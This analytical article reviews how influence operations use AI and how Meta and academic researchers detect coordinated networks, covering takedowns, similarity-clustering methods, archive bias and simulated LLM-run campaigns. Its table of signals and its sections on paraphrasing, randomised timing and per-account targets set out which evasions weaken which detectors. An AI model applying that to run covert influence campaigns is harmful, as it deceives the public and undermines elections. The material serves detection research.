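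The operators soon returned, but they gave up elaborate personas and tried to open many accounts quickly. One set joined conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. The other posed as Americans but stayed mostly inactive, and Meta thinks the operators were holding these accounts in reserve. The new accounts did little except comment. Automated systems removed some of them, and investigators found the others that they could link to the network.

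Removal therefore made the operation cruder, at least in the part Meta could see. This description omits any returning accounts that Meta failed to recognise, which might well have been the better disguised ones. The change also suggests that AI had not made whole personas easy to replace. The operators could already generate convincing photographs, but they stopped building detailed characters once they had to work fast.

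### The Israeli commercial network

The Israeli influence-for-hire network had a similar structure but automated its lower tier. Its operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child". The main accounts, or "mothers", posed as local news sources, religious organisations, civic groups and political activists. Automated accounts, or "children", supplied AI-written comments.

Meta found that the messages varied by country and, probably, by client. In France, the network created brands to attack candidates before the 2026 municipal elections and warn of "Islamization". It spread partisan material in Togo and Gabon, criticised the governments of Iran and Angola, and ran campaigns against immigrants and Muslims in Britain and Australia. A small cluster of automated accounts also commented on New York's mayoral race and posted in local Facebook Groups.

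Searching for repeated text exposes many older automated accounts, but it would have found much less here. The accounts still had to comment under the right posts, because a "child" is useful only if it supports its "mother". When hundreds of accounts keep returning to the same few profiles, they form a pattern, however well their comments are written. Outside researchers look for such patterns with similarity measures computed from public posts, while Meta can combine them with login and device data.

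A platform could catch such a network this way, but Meta does not disclose how it caught this one. It says only that its investigation into suspected activity in the region found links to individuals in Israel. The network may have been easier to catch because it used the same tactics for every country it targeted. Reusing a method saves a firm money, but it also lets investigators who recognise the method in one campaign look for it in the next. Payments would have revealed little, since the network spent only about $100 on ads.

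### Invented people with matching photos and videos

Meta identifies three trends in how influence networks now use AI. Some networks, like the Israeli one, automate their work by building models into software that produces and distributes material. Operators also combine AI-generated text, pictures and video in a single persona, and they now routinely use generated video for personas.

The operators gave the Burke Institute's fictitious staff AI-made portraits and videos. They also published a "Burke Sovereignty Index", which supposedly measured countries' independence, and placed papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites. Anyone who searched for one of these people could find a portrait, a career and publications.

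Several other networks did something similar on a smaller scale. A Russian network that targeted Armenia's election made videos whose characters matched their profile photos, which would previously have taken considerable manual work. Meta reported that the Pakistani military's network used AI video to create photorealistic journalists who appeared in interviews. The network also used stolen photographs of real people for some profiles.

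Investigators can sometimes expose a stolen photograph by finding the original, but a generated face has no original. Videos and biographies made to match the face also remove contradictions that used to expose careless operators. Meta says forensic analysis can still identify AI-generated video in most of the cases it reviewed, but ordinary users rarely have the tools or a reason to run such an analysis.

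A persona has to reach people through accounts, and the way those accounts post can reveal automation even when AI has varied the articles they promote. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its fake news websites and gave the supposed journalists their own accounts. One cluster of the accounts that promoted its material posted identical messages within moments of each other, which suggested that a script was posting them.

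### What language models remove

The table separates the traces that a language model can remove from those that depend on other resources. These judgements are based on how each signal arises. Meta has published no measurements of them, so the last column gives the type of cost but not its size.

| Signal and what produces it | Do language models remove it? | What hiding it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|
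| Shared devices: one person runs several accounts | No | Equipment, and slower work |
| Network addresses: operators log in from their real location or through proxies | No | Continuing fees, and proxies can look suspicious |
| Phone numbers and payments that do not fit the persona | No | Access to local numbers and payment methods, or doing without ads |
| Creation bursts: a script opens many accounts together | They can fix implausible names, but the burst remains | Slower growth and a long wait before use |
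| Shared administrators and simultaneous renaming: one team manages many Pages | Not by writing posts, though a model that runs accounts could vary the timing | More accounts to maintain and slower launches |
| Amplification: many accounts support the same few profiles | They remove repeated wording, but the accounts still share a target | Less reach from each account |
| Links to earlier networks: operators reuse equipment, websites and habits | They can change the writing style and personas, but not the infrastructure | Rebuilding from scratch and losing an audience |
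| Stolen photos and inconsistent biographies: operators invent people cheaply | Largely, with the help of image and video models | Little for a photo, more for a persona that stays consistent |
| Language errors and copied text: operators write in a foreign language or in bulk | Largely | Little |

The AI-assisted networks in Meta's reports mainly reduced the signals in the last two rows. An AI-run network could also weaken signals that come from human working habits, such as posting at the same time. It would still need accounts, connections and usually money, but could use them less regularly.

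### Does behavioural detection still work?

In August 2026, Meta concluded that behavioural detection remains effective against influence operations that use AI. It had taken a similar view the year before, writing that it had "yet to see AI enable a step change" in operators' ability to evade detection. In the earlier report, Meta defined behavioural signals as patterns of activity and interaction that do not depend on content. Its 2026 conclusion also covers technical indicators and analysis of the connections between accounts.

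Meta plausibly argues that these methods should last because operators can automate writing but still need real-world infrastructure, knowledge of how to run an operation and a way to coordinate their work. Its fraud investigators have found similar limits among scammers, who now use AI at every stage but still struggle to set up financial entities that can receive, move and launder money. Influence networks often need less money than scams do, so this obstacle matters less to them, but accounts and devices remain a constraint for both.

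The caught networks support part of Meta's conclusion. Some of them used clean devices, proxies and realistic AI-made personas, and investigators still connected their accounts, so the signals can work against AI-assisted networks. But this sample, too, contains only networks that somebody caught. Meta's case studies could have looked the same if it had missed ten networks for each one it found. Because of this survivorship bias, we can't calculate a detection rate from the cases.

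At first sight, the presence of AI in every influence network in Meta's August report suggests that AI does not help networks hide, since otherwise the ones without AI should make up more of the catch. Whether it does depends on how many networks use AI in the first place. Let *p* be the share of active networks that use it, *a* the detection rate for those networks and *h* the rate for the others. The expected share of AI users among the networks caught is then:

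*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

Suppose that platforms catch only 10% of networks that use AI but 80% of the others. If 90% of active networks use AI, they should make up about 53% of those caught. The chance that all twelve networks in a sample like Meta's used AI would then be about 1 in 2,000, assuming the cases are independent. Meta's finding would therefore be strong evidence against such a large drop in detection. But if 99% of active networks use AI, they should make up about 93% of those caught, and the chance that all twelve used it rises to about 39%. When nearly every network uses AI, finding it in every case is almost no evidence of whether it helps networks hide. Meta's category also mixes networks that generated a profile photo with those that automated their comments, and only the latter could show much about AI-run accounts.

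In parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, a Meta representative said that the company had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year and had found over 99% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta disabled, so it does not show what share of all fake accounts Meta found. In the earlier example of a 20-account network, a detector that found 16 accounts before any user reported them would score 100% on this measure, although four remained active.

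Some of the cases also limit what Meta can claim for its own signals. Meta found the Burke Institute network, which had unusually complete personas, after a tip from the AI company OpenAI, which sees what customers ask its models to do. Nobody can say whether Meta would have found the network without that tip. For the dormant Pakistani accounts, Meta acknowledges that it had no behavioural signals to use.

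Detection can also take years. The network aimed at Azerbaijan that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025 had been active since 2022 and had grown to 730 assets. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that the 35-account network that posed as Americans had gained thousands of followers before its removal. Meta reported about 79,400 followers on Instagram. Takedown totals still count a removal as a success when the network operated through an election and lost its accounts a year later.

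In the same report, Meta says that its observations of attempts to misuse its AI models for hacking are "shaped by where and how we look". The influence cases it finds also depend on where and how it looks.

Meta calls the defenders' advantage "real but not permanent" and expects it to shrink as agentic models become easier to obtain. It also thinks that in the next phase, how large operations grow and how quickly they adapt may matter more than the quality of AI-made content. The networks it has caught so far offer little evidence about that phase, because people still planned most of what the accounts did.

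## Measuring coordination from public posts

Outside researchers lack platforms' private data, so they search public posts for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "coordinated behaviour" for this exceptional similarity, whether or not the accounts are authentic.

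### From shared traces to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general framework that later researchers have widely adopted. It starts from a *trace*, meaning any kind of action that leaves a public record. Their five case studies used account names, images, sequences of hashtags, reposts and timing. In one, they looked for accounts that kept reposting the same attacks on the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. With shared links as the trace, an analyst would proceed as follows:

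1. List the links that each account posted.
2. Turn each list into a vector, which has one number for every link in the dataset.
3. Reduce the numbers for links that many accounts posted.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of vectors is.
5. Connect only the pairs whose similarity is improbably high.
6. Extract the clusters of connected accounts.

The third step usually relies on a weighting called TF-IDF, which search engines also use. The weight of link *k* for account *i* is:

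*w*(*i*, *k*) = *f*(*i*, *k*) × log(*N* / *n*(*k*))

Here *f*(*i*, *k*) is the number of times account *i* posted link *k*, *N* is the number of accounts in the dataset, and *n*(*k*) is the number of accounts that posted the link. A link that every account posted gets a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0.

The fourth step uses cosine similarity, where each sum runs over all links *k*:

sim(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *k*) *w*(*j*, *k*) / (√Σ *w*(*i*, *k*)² × √Σ *w*(*j*, *k*)²)

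The result is 0 if two accounts have no links in common and 1 if they posted the same links in the same proportions.

Suppose two accounts each posted four different links, once per link, and three of the links were the same. Without weighting, the similarity is 3 / (√4 × √4) = 0.75. If the dataset contains 10,000 accounts, a viral link that 1,000 of them posted has a weight of log₁₀(10,000 / 1,000) = 1, and an obscure link that 10 of them posted has a weight of 3.

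| The three links in common | Each account's other link | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Viral (weight 1) | Obscure (weight 3) | 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25 |
| Obscure (weight 3) | Viral (weight 1) | 27 / (27 + 1) = 0.96 |
| Viral (weight 1) | Viral (weight 1) | 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 |

In the first row, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.25 because the accounts have only popular links in common. In the second, it rises to 0.96 because both accounts posted three links that hardly anyone else did. The last row shows a weakness of cosine similarity. It compares proportions, so when the accounts posted only viral links, the lower weights cancel out and the score stays at 0.75.

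Accounts with few reposts cause a similar problem, because any two accounts whose only repost was the same message have a similarity of 1. In their White Helmets study, Pacheco and colleagues therefore excluded accounts with fewer than ten reposts.

They then kept only the top 0.5% of connections. Di Marco and colleagues describe a similar rule that keeps the top 1%. Such rules are easy to apply, but they keep some connections even when every account is independent. If 5 million pairs of accounts have some similarity, the top 0.5% is 25,000 connections. *Unmasking the web of deceit*, which analysed 49 million tweets from six countries, found that the usual filtering did not consistently identify the accounts driving an operation. A cut-off that works for one campaign may therefore fail on another.

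In the last step, Pacheco and colleagues group accounts into connected components, in which a chain of connections joins every account to every other. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. A single busy account can therefore merge two otherwise separate groups.

Loru, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2026) replace part of this procedure by measuring similarity through data compression. Two records with the same patterns take up less space when a program compresses them together than when it compresses them separately. The method can use any trace from any platform, so it could help on newer services that researchers have studied less than X.

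### When real people act alike

All these methods assume that genuine users act independently, which is often untrue. Campaign volunteers coordinate without pretending to be anyone else, and so do fans of a band who agree to post a hashtag at the same hour. Di Marco and colleagues note that viral trends, memes and waves of hashtags can also align the behaviour of people who aren't coordinating, through emotion or a shared identity. Pacheco and colleagues mention social movements as a source of false matches, along with website share buttons that fill in the same text for everyone who clicks them.

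The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) describes coordination as a process in which several connected actors pursue goals. This description fits a party's volunteers as well as a troll farm. Di Marco and colleagues ran into this ambiguity with 11.3 million tweets about the 2019 British general election. They could label accounts as coordinated, but not as inauthentic, because the data didn't show who ran them.

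Researchers can set a stricter test for coordination by requiring accounts to act at nearly the same time repeatedly. Several people may well share the same link, as *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) points out in discussing earlier work, but they are unlikely to keep doing so within a short interval unless they coordinate. In *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data*, Jahn and Rendsvig (2023) describe a rule that connects two accounts only if they posted or reposted the same message within a minute of each other more than ten times.

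Even this rule can flag enthusiasts. Suppose two supporters of a party independently repost the same 200 messages, each at a random moment in the first hour after a message appears. By chance, they will repost about 7 of the messages within a minute of each other, or about 32 within five minutes. The same number of matches is therefore much weaker evidence of coordination between very active accounts than between quiet ones. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, by Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, combines several traces with repeated timing so that a coincidence in one of them counts for less.

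A comparison group gives a more direct test. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025) combines posts from 26 campaigns that a platform had identified with more than 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts, which discussed similar topics at the same time. If the control accounts resemble one another as much as those in the suspected network do, the topic itself may explain the similarity.

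Wang and colleagues reported that thirteen states interacted strategically through their covert Twitter accounts, but a comparison with control accounts overturned that claim. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) first mapped the connections between states' accounts without a control group. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates appeared to have some relationship with Qatar, and Russia, China and Iran also seemed to coordinate. The researchers then ran 197 statistical tests across pairs of states and kinds of behaviour, and none found significantly more similarity or interaction than among control accounts. For reposts between the Egyptian–Emirati and Qatari accounts, the *p*-value was 0.49, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

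The tests show that people who argue about the same events can easily look like they are conspiring, but they do not rule out cooperation between states. Control data existed for only some known operations, and Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that choosing control users by hashtag can make the comparison too broad or too narrow.

### Combining who posts with what they push

In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Clemson University researchers Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) look for accounts that have similar characteristics and also push similar narratives. Genuine supporters often promote the same ideas, and thousands of ordinary users have empty profiles, so a group that stands out in both respects is more suspicious than one that stands out in only one. The method is *unsupervised*, meaning it works without examples of known fake accounts.

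An analyst first collects posts on a topic. The method then marks accounts with *flags*, which are weak signs of inauthenticity. The Clemson researchers used five:

- an unverified profile without a description
- an unverified profile with fewer than 100 tweets
- text that several accounts duplicated more than ten times in all
- an unusual app for posting
- an average of more than 100 tweets a day

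The method treats each hashtag as a narrative, which is crude but easy to automate. From the thousands of hashtags in a topic, it selects 40 whose users have flags at unusual rates. It gives more weight to rates based on more users, so 100 users with a flag out of 200 count for more than 1 out of 2.

The method then sorts accounts into four groups. It assumes that one group contains nearly everybody and behaves like the average user, while the other three are tiny and may behave very differently. It estimates how common each flag and hashtag is in each group, and at the same time how likely each account is to belong there. This follows Bayes' theorem:

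P(group | flags, hashtags) ∝ P(flags, hashtags | group) × P(group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An account probably belongs to a small group if its combination of traits is common enough in the group, compared with ordinary users, to outweigh the group's small size.

Twitter had released about 1,200 accounts from a Chinese operation that posted about Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. In one test, researchers mixed these with 450,000 other accounts that discussed the region. Of the operation's accounts, 98% had no profile description and 93% used the hashtag #xinjiang, compared with 21% and 12% of the others. If the two traits are independent within each group, about 1,100 of the operation's accounts have both, but so do about 11,300 others. An account with both traits therefore has only about a 9% chance of belonging to the operation.

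Far fewer accounts used #unhumanrightscouncil, only 6% of the operation's and 0.003% of the others. By the same calculation, an account with this hashtag and no description has about a 96% chance of belonging to the operation. But the two traits together would identify only about 70 of the 1,200 accounts. The full method combines many flags and hashtags because the common ones catch too many innocent people and the rare ones miss most of the network.

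Smith and colleagues tested the method on four topics that contained five known operations, three from China and one each from Iran and Russia. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve. They ranked the accounts from most to least suspicious, then averaged the precision as they lowered the cut-off and the detection rate rose from 0 to 100%. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate.

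| Topic and origin of the operation | Operation accounts / other accounts | Random ranking | Flags only | Hashtags only | Both | With known examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2021 (China, two operations) | 1,300 / 450,000 | 0.0030 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong, 2020 (China) | 2,100 / 970,000 | 0.0021 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| US presidential debates, 2020 (Iran) | 59 / 110,000 | 0.00053 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
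| Black Lives Matter, 2016 (Russia) | 121 / 69,800 | 0.0017 | 0.0055 | 0.083 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Combining flags and hashtags worked better than using either alone on every topic. In the version that *EPJ Data Science* published in March 2025, Smith and colleagues also report that the method detected the accounts much better than two existing unsupervised methods on all four topics. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of hashtags. When the researchers used the most frequent hashtags instead of the suspicious ones, the Xinjiang score fell from 0.90 to 0.015.

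The weakest result was for Black Lives Matter, where IRA staff impersonated American activists. The score of 0.13 is 76 times better than chance, but most of the accounts on a list long enough to catch much of the network would still be false alarms, at least by Twitter's labels. Flags alone were almost useless there, probably because the operators had given their personas descriptions and a history of posts. Even a version trained on the known accounts reached only 0.49. Language models would make personas of that quality easier to maintain, so this result may be a better guide to future networks than the 0.90 for Xinjiang.

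The method's groupings also changed substantially from one run to the next, so the researchers averaged 20 runs for most topics and 40 for Black Lives Matter. One Xinjiang run found all 89 accounts of the smaller Chinese operation with no false positives, but the researchers had picked that run because it matched the known answers, which an analyst looking for an unknown network could not do.

The method's main assumption can also fail. A sudden protest brings newcomers to a platform, many of whom will have empty profiles and use the same few hashtags. Their accounts would match on both characteristics and narrative without any deception.

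### Why takedown archives give misleading scores

To score a detector, researchers need to know which accounts are fake. They usually rely on archives of networks that platforms have removed and treat every other account as genuine. Smith and colleagues state this assumption and note that if their method detected an operation Twitter had missed, its scores would be too low, because each correct detection would count as an error.

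Suppose a discussion contains two fake networks of 20 accounts each. The platform removed and archived one network but never noticed the other. Researchers then test two detectors on the discussion.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged in the archived network | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Accounts flagged in the unknown network | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 8 | 4 |
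| Precision according to the archive | 16 / 40 = 40% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Actual precision | 32 / 40 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Detection rate according to the archive | 16 / 20 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Actual detection rate | 32 / 40 = 80% | 16 / 40 = 40% |

Detectors A and B are equally precise, and A finds twice as many fake accounts. But when they are scored against the archive, B appears twice as precise as A, and both appear to find the same number of fake accounts. Researchers who relied on these scores would discard A, which could find new networks, and keep B, which finds only what the platform has already found.

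The error can also overstate a detector's performance. B's measured detection rate is twice its true rate because the archive leaves out the network B missed. This is likely to happen whenever a detector relies on the same signs the platform used to find networks. A high score then means that the detector's results match the platform's, but it provides little information about the networks both miss.

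*ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025) reports some of the highest scores. Its system learns from the pattern of replies and reposts around each account and, on Reddit, from the text of the account's posts. It reached an average F1 score of about 96% on Reddit and 98% on X. F1 is 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), so it is high only when both precision and detection rate are high.

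For Reddit, Saeed and colleagues started with Russian accounts that the company had already identified and added users who had replied to those accounts or reposted the same titles. They trained the system on 80% of the accounts and tested it on the rest. This shows that the system can help complete a takedown by finding the remaining members of a network when investigators already know most of them. Finding a network nobody has noticed is much harder. The number of connections an account had was among the system's best clues on Reddit, which may partly reflect the fact that the researchers collected the dataset around the fake accounts.

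Labels can be wrong as well as missing, as when Twitter attributed 228 accounts to the wrong country. The accounts presumed innocent may also be unrepresentative. For the Black Lives Matter test, the Clemson researchers collected ordinary tweets from June 2016 that were still online in July 2023. This comparison group therefore excluded any account that Twitter had suspended in the meantime, including fake accounts removed as spam.

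Researchers can avoid some of these problems by arranging some coordinated activity themselves, so that they know part of what their method should find. Jahn and Rendsvig bought likes from online vendors for posts under #dkpol, a hashtag for Danish politics, and then searched a month of data for groups of accounts that had liked exactly the same tweets. They found the accounts they had paid for. They also found other groups with identical likes, but had no way to tell whether anyone had organised them. A single like was enough to place an account in a group, so some of the matches could easily be coincidences.

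### What rewriting by a language model changes

If an operator has a language model reword the same message for each account, how much this helps the network hide depends on which trace of coordination researchers use.

*Shared text* loses the most value as a signal. Pantè and colleagues compare posts by the words in them, after removing common words, links and hashtags. "Data centres push up power bills" and "Server farms are raising what households pay for electricity" have no words in common, so this method gives them a similarity of zero. Newer software can compare meanings and would probably match the two sentences, but it would also match them with genuine complaints about electricity prices. By rewording posts, the operator can force researchers to look for shared opinions, which are much weaker evidence of coordination than shared wording. Rewording would also remove duplicated text,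 one of the five Clemson flags.

Hashtags are harder to vary than wording. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues anticipated that operators could use GPT-2, an early language model, to paraphrase their posts, but they expected the sequences of hashtags to remain. An operator could tell a model to shuffle or drop hashtags, but making a hashtag trend requires repeating it.

*Links* also remain when posts are reworded, if the network exists to send readers to a particular website. The operator can spread the material over many addresses or domains, but has to pay for and maintain them.

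*Reposts and likes* contain no text to rewrite, so the accounts still share a target, as the Israeli network's "child" accounts did. An operator can hide the shared target by having the accounts promote other people's posts too, or by assigning each account a different part of the network to support, but then needs more accounts or more activity to give a post the same boost.

Replies also reveal a shared target, even when a language model varies their wording. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) studied networks that flooded posts by journalists, news organisations and politicians with replies. They trained one model to recognise the posts under attack and another to recognise the attacking accounts. The second reached an AUC of 0.97, meaning it would rate a random attacker as more suspicious than a random ordinary replier 97% of the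 time. The labels came from known operations, so the results have the limitations described above.

*Timing* does not depend on text either, but it is easy to change. A script can add random delays, and Jahn and Rendsvig cite earlier research in which detectors struggled with "like farms" that delivered likes slowly. Delays somewhat weaken a campaign that needs a burst of activity to make a topic trend, but they hardly affect one that builds trust over months.

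The network's goal underlies all these traces. Its accounts have to promote or attack something in common, or there is no reason to run them together. This shared goal is the most durable trace, but also the one that genuine supporters are most likely to match. An AI-run network could further weaken the other traces by choosing a separate target and schedule for each account. But Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that language-model agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control, so accounts run by a model do not automatically look independent.

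Operators don't always use the disguises available to them. Matryoshka, a pro-Russian operation that publishes fabricated news reports, targeted Germany's state and municipal elections in the summer of 2026. Maristany de las Casas (2026) examined 269 of its posts on X in *An old dog with no new tricks*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. About 40% of its videos seemed to have AI-generated voices, some imitating celebrities, but almost everything else about the operation was predictable.

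The accounts posted only from Monday to Friday, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. German time, and 61% of the posts appeared between 3 and 7 p.m. A typical post consisted of one sentence, a fake news video or image, and tags for many media organisations (16 in one example). Most of the accusations had appeared in the operation's earlier campaigns, including those in Hungary and Armenia, and some videos were identical except for a new hashtag. Only seven posts were written in German, although most of the impersonated outlets were German.

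The audience also looked artificial. One account with two followers received 110,200 views and 405 likes on its only post, but no comments. Another post got all its likes in a single spike within an hour of publication.

A language model could have translated the posts into good German and corrected a Spanish post that called the Free Democratic Party "SvDP", apparently from its Russian abbreviation. Those fixes would not have changed the office hours, the tags or the recycled videos. Maristany de las Casas advises observers to combine such indicators because none is proof by itself.

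ISD knew the operation's habits from previous elections, so it could easily have missed any accounts that the same operators ran in fluent German, at weekends and without the tags.

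## How well detectors find accounts run by language models

To find out how detectors cope with AI-run networks, researchers need accounts that they know a language model is running. They have found few of these on real platforms, so they have mostly made their own. Their experiments test three different abilities:

- **Recognising machine-written text:** did a model write this post?
- **Recognising an automated account:** does software run this account?
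- **Recognising a shared controller:** does one operation run these accounts?

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes content-level, account-level and campaign-level detection, which can give different answers for the same account. An engineer who uses a chatbot to correct her English is posting machine-written text from a genuine account. A bot that publishes earthquake warnings is automated but doesn't deceive anyone. The freelancers whom Russian sponsors hired in Africa were real people, but they worked for one operation. Takedowns of coordinated networks depend mainly on recognising a shared controller, but many detectors that researchers test on AI-run accounts work at the content or account level instead.

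### Rewritten campaigns in real Telegram data

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well detectors recognise a shared controller. They collected 1.07 million messages, dated March to August 2025, from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. About a fifth of the messages concerned Israel's conflicts with Gaza and Iran. They then added invented campaigns to the dataset, without posting anything on Telegram.

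Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For each channel, Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, imitated the voice of a real channel and wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most campaigns, each channel also posted four messages a day pushing a fictional story, such as one about a nonexistent relief group diverting aid. The researchers tried 20 campaign designs and generated each one three times.

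Five detectors ranked the channels by how suspicious they looked, each using a different signal: identical text, shared links, simultaneous posting, similar wording or similar meaning. The meaning detector turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. The table gives each detector's AUC (guessing would score 0.5) for campaigns of ten channels without links.

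| Campaign | Identical text | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted at different times | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Russian and English, posted at different times | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Quiet campaign, paraphrased | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
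| Quiet campaign, each channel in its own voice | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Paraphrasing made the identical-text detector useless, and varied posting times did the same to the timing detector. The link detector was perfect when the campaign's posts shared a link and no better than guessing otherwise. The similar-wording detector still partly worked after paraphrasing because the invented names stayed the same, but its AUC fell to 0.63 when the campaign had only five channels.

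Matching posts by meaning still detected every campaign that posted its story four times a day. This method can also flag genuine users who share an opinion, but it rarely did so here. When the cut-off was set to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, the detector flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary ones.

Quiet campaigns, which pushed vaguer stories less often, were much harder to find. The detector's AUC of 0.87 on one such campaign means that about 13% of ordinary channels, or 25 of the 195, ranked above a typical campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels in each of the campaign's three versions would have found about one campaign channel among the 30. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32, so four out of five flags would be wrong. That proportion would probably be higher on a real platform,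 where campaign channels probably make up far less than the roughly 5% they did in this test.

The false alarms also fell unevenly across political groups. For the same quiet campaign, the detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 16% of pro-Russian ones, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. In another test, during the war between Iran and Israel, the wording detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies or official sources resemble one another without any secret coordination. A platform that lowered its cut-off to catch quiet campaigns would therefore wrongly accuse some communities far more often than others.

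The perfect scores for louder campaigns may be somewhat optimistic. One model wrote all the cover posts in response to the same day's headlines, so the campaign channels may have resembled one another more than real ones would. The channels also had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use old accounts. On the other hand, the detectors used only public posts, while a platform can also check devices and logins.

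### What simulated platforms can show

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of Telegram, which they call a digital twin. The same model ran 100 channels based on real ones, while 20 state-affiliated channels replayed their real messages. The simulation was realistic in some ways. Its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated at 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a statistical model without AI. When the war began on June 13, 2025, the simulated channels more than doubled their posts about the conflict, although their instructions did not mention a war. Posts on the real channels rose more than tenfold.

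The detectors failed inside this simulation. The meaning detector had found one paraphrased campaign perfectly among real channels, but its AUC for that campaign fell to about 0.6 here. Across all the simulated campaigns, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones. The main problem was that the ordinary channels were too similar, because one model wrote all their reactions to the same news. Their median coordination score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels. The campaign channels were also harder to spot because they published more cover material than before.

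The simulation also showed that people persuaded by a campaign can be mistaken for its members, a problem that could affect real platforms. In two runs where ordinary channels could see a paraphrased campaign, 15 of them repeated its story in their own posts. The meaning detector wrongly flagged 11 of the 15 in each run.

A study presented at the 2026 Web Conference points the other way. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, had Llama 3.3 70B run 50 accounts on a simulated version of X. Ten accounts were to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half of whom leaned toward the campaign's side. The researchers ran three versions, each three times:

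| Measure | Shared goal only | Agents know their teammates | Agents also vote on strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts by campaign agents that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of ordinary agents' posts | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Overlap in what ordinary agents reposted | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

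Even when campaign agents did not know who their teammates were, 82% of their reposts were of teammates' posts, although each agent's nine teammates made up only 18% of the accounts it could repost. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate without human guidance, and that knowing who their teammates are helps them almost as much as planning together does.

It is less clear how much of this coordination was spontaneous. The agents shared a goal, hashtag and underlying model. The main text says they received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix says the prompt naming their teammates included "explicit instructions for coordination". Those instructions could explain part of the increase from the first version to the second, though not the strong coordination in the first.

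A detector that looked for similar posts or shared reposts would probably have picked out the ten campaign agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, though they did not test one. In TeleTwin's simulation, by contrast, the campaign blended in with ordinary channels. Much of this difference arises because Orlando and colleagues gave ordinary agents opposing political views, whereas TeleTwin's agents all reacted to the same stream of official news. How easily a detector finds a simulated network therefore depends heavily on how varied the designers make the ordinary agents.

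A larger simulation does not solve this problem. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to simulate influence campaigns with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 campaign accounts. They repeated each of two designs 13 times, pairing every run with one that had no campaign, and also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts. Compared with the runs without a campaign, civilians' average opinions moved 0.13 to 0.34 points in the intended direction on a ten-point scale.

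Those movements depend on a formula that the researchers chose. When a civilian sees a relevant post, the program multiplies seven quantities, including the post's persuasiveness (as judged by a language model), the civilian's trust in its source and the effect of repetition. Olejnik and colleagues say that the results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

*IO Factory* does not test detectors either, and its design could make a campaign unusually easy to find. The campaign passes through ten phases, such as preparing accounts, producing content and amplifying it. The program limits what campaign accounts can do in each phase, so they may all start pushing the story at about the same time. The simulation's score for coordinated posting was 1.000 in every campaign run of both main designs, so it cannot show whether some campaigns would be harder to detect than others.

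In an independent study, *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) compared simulated AI-powered bots with data on real bots and people. The simulated bots differed from both in their language and in their connections to other accounts.

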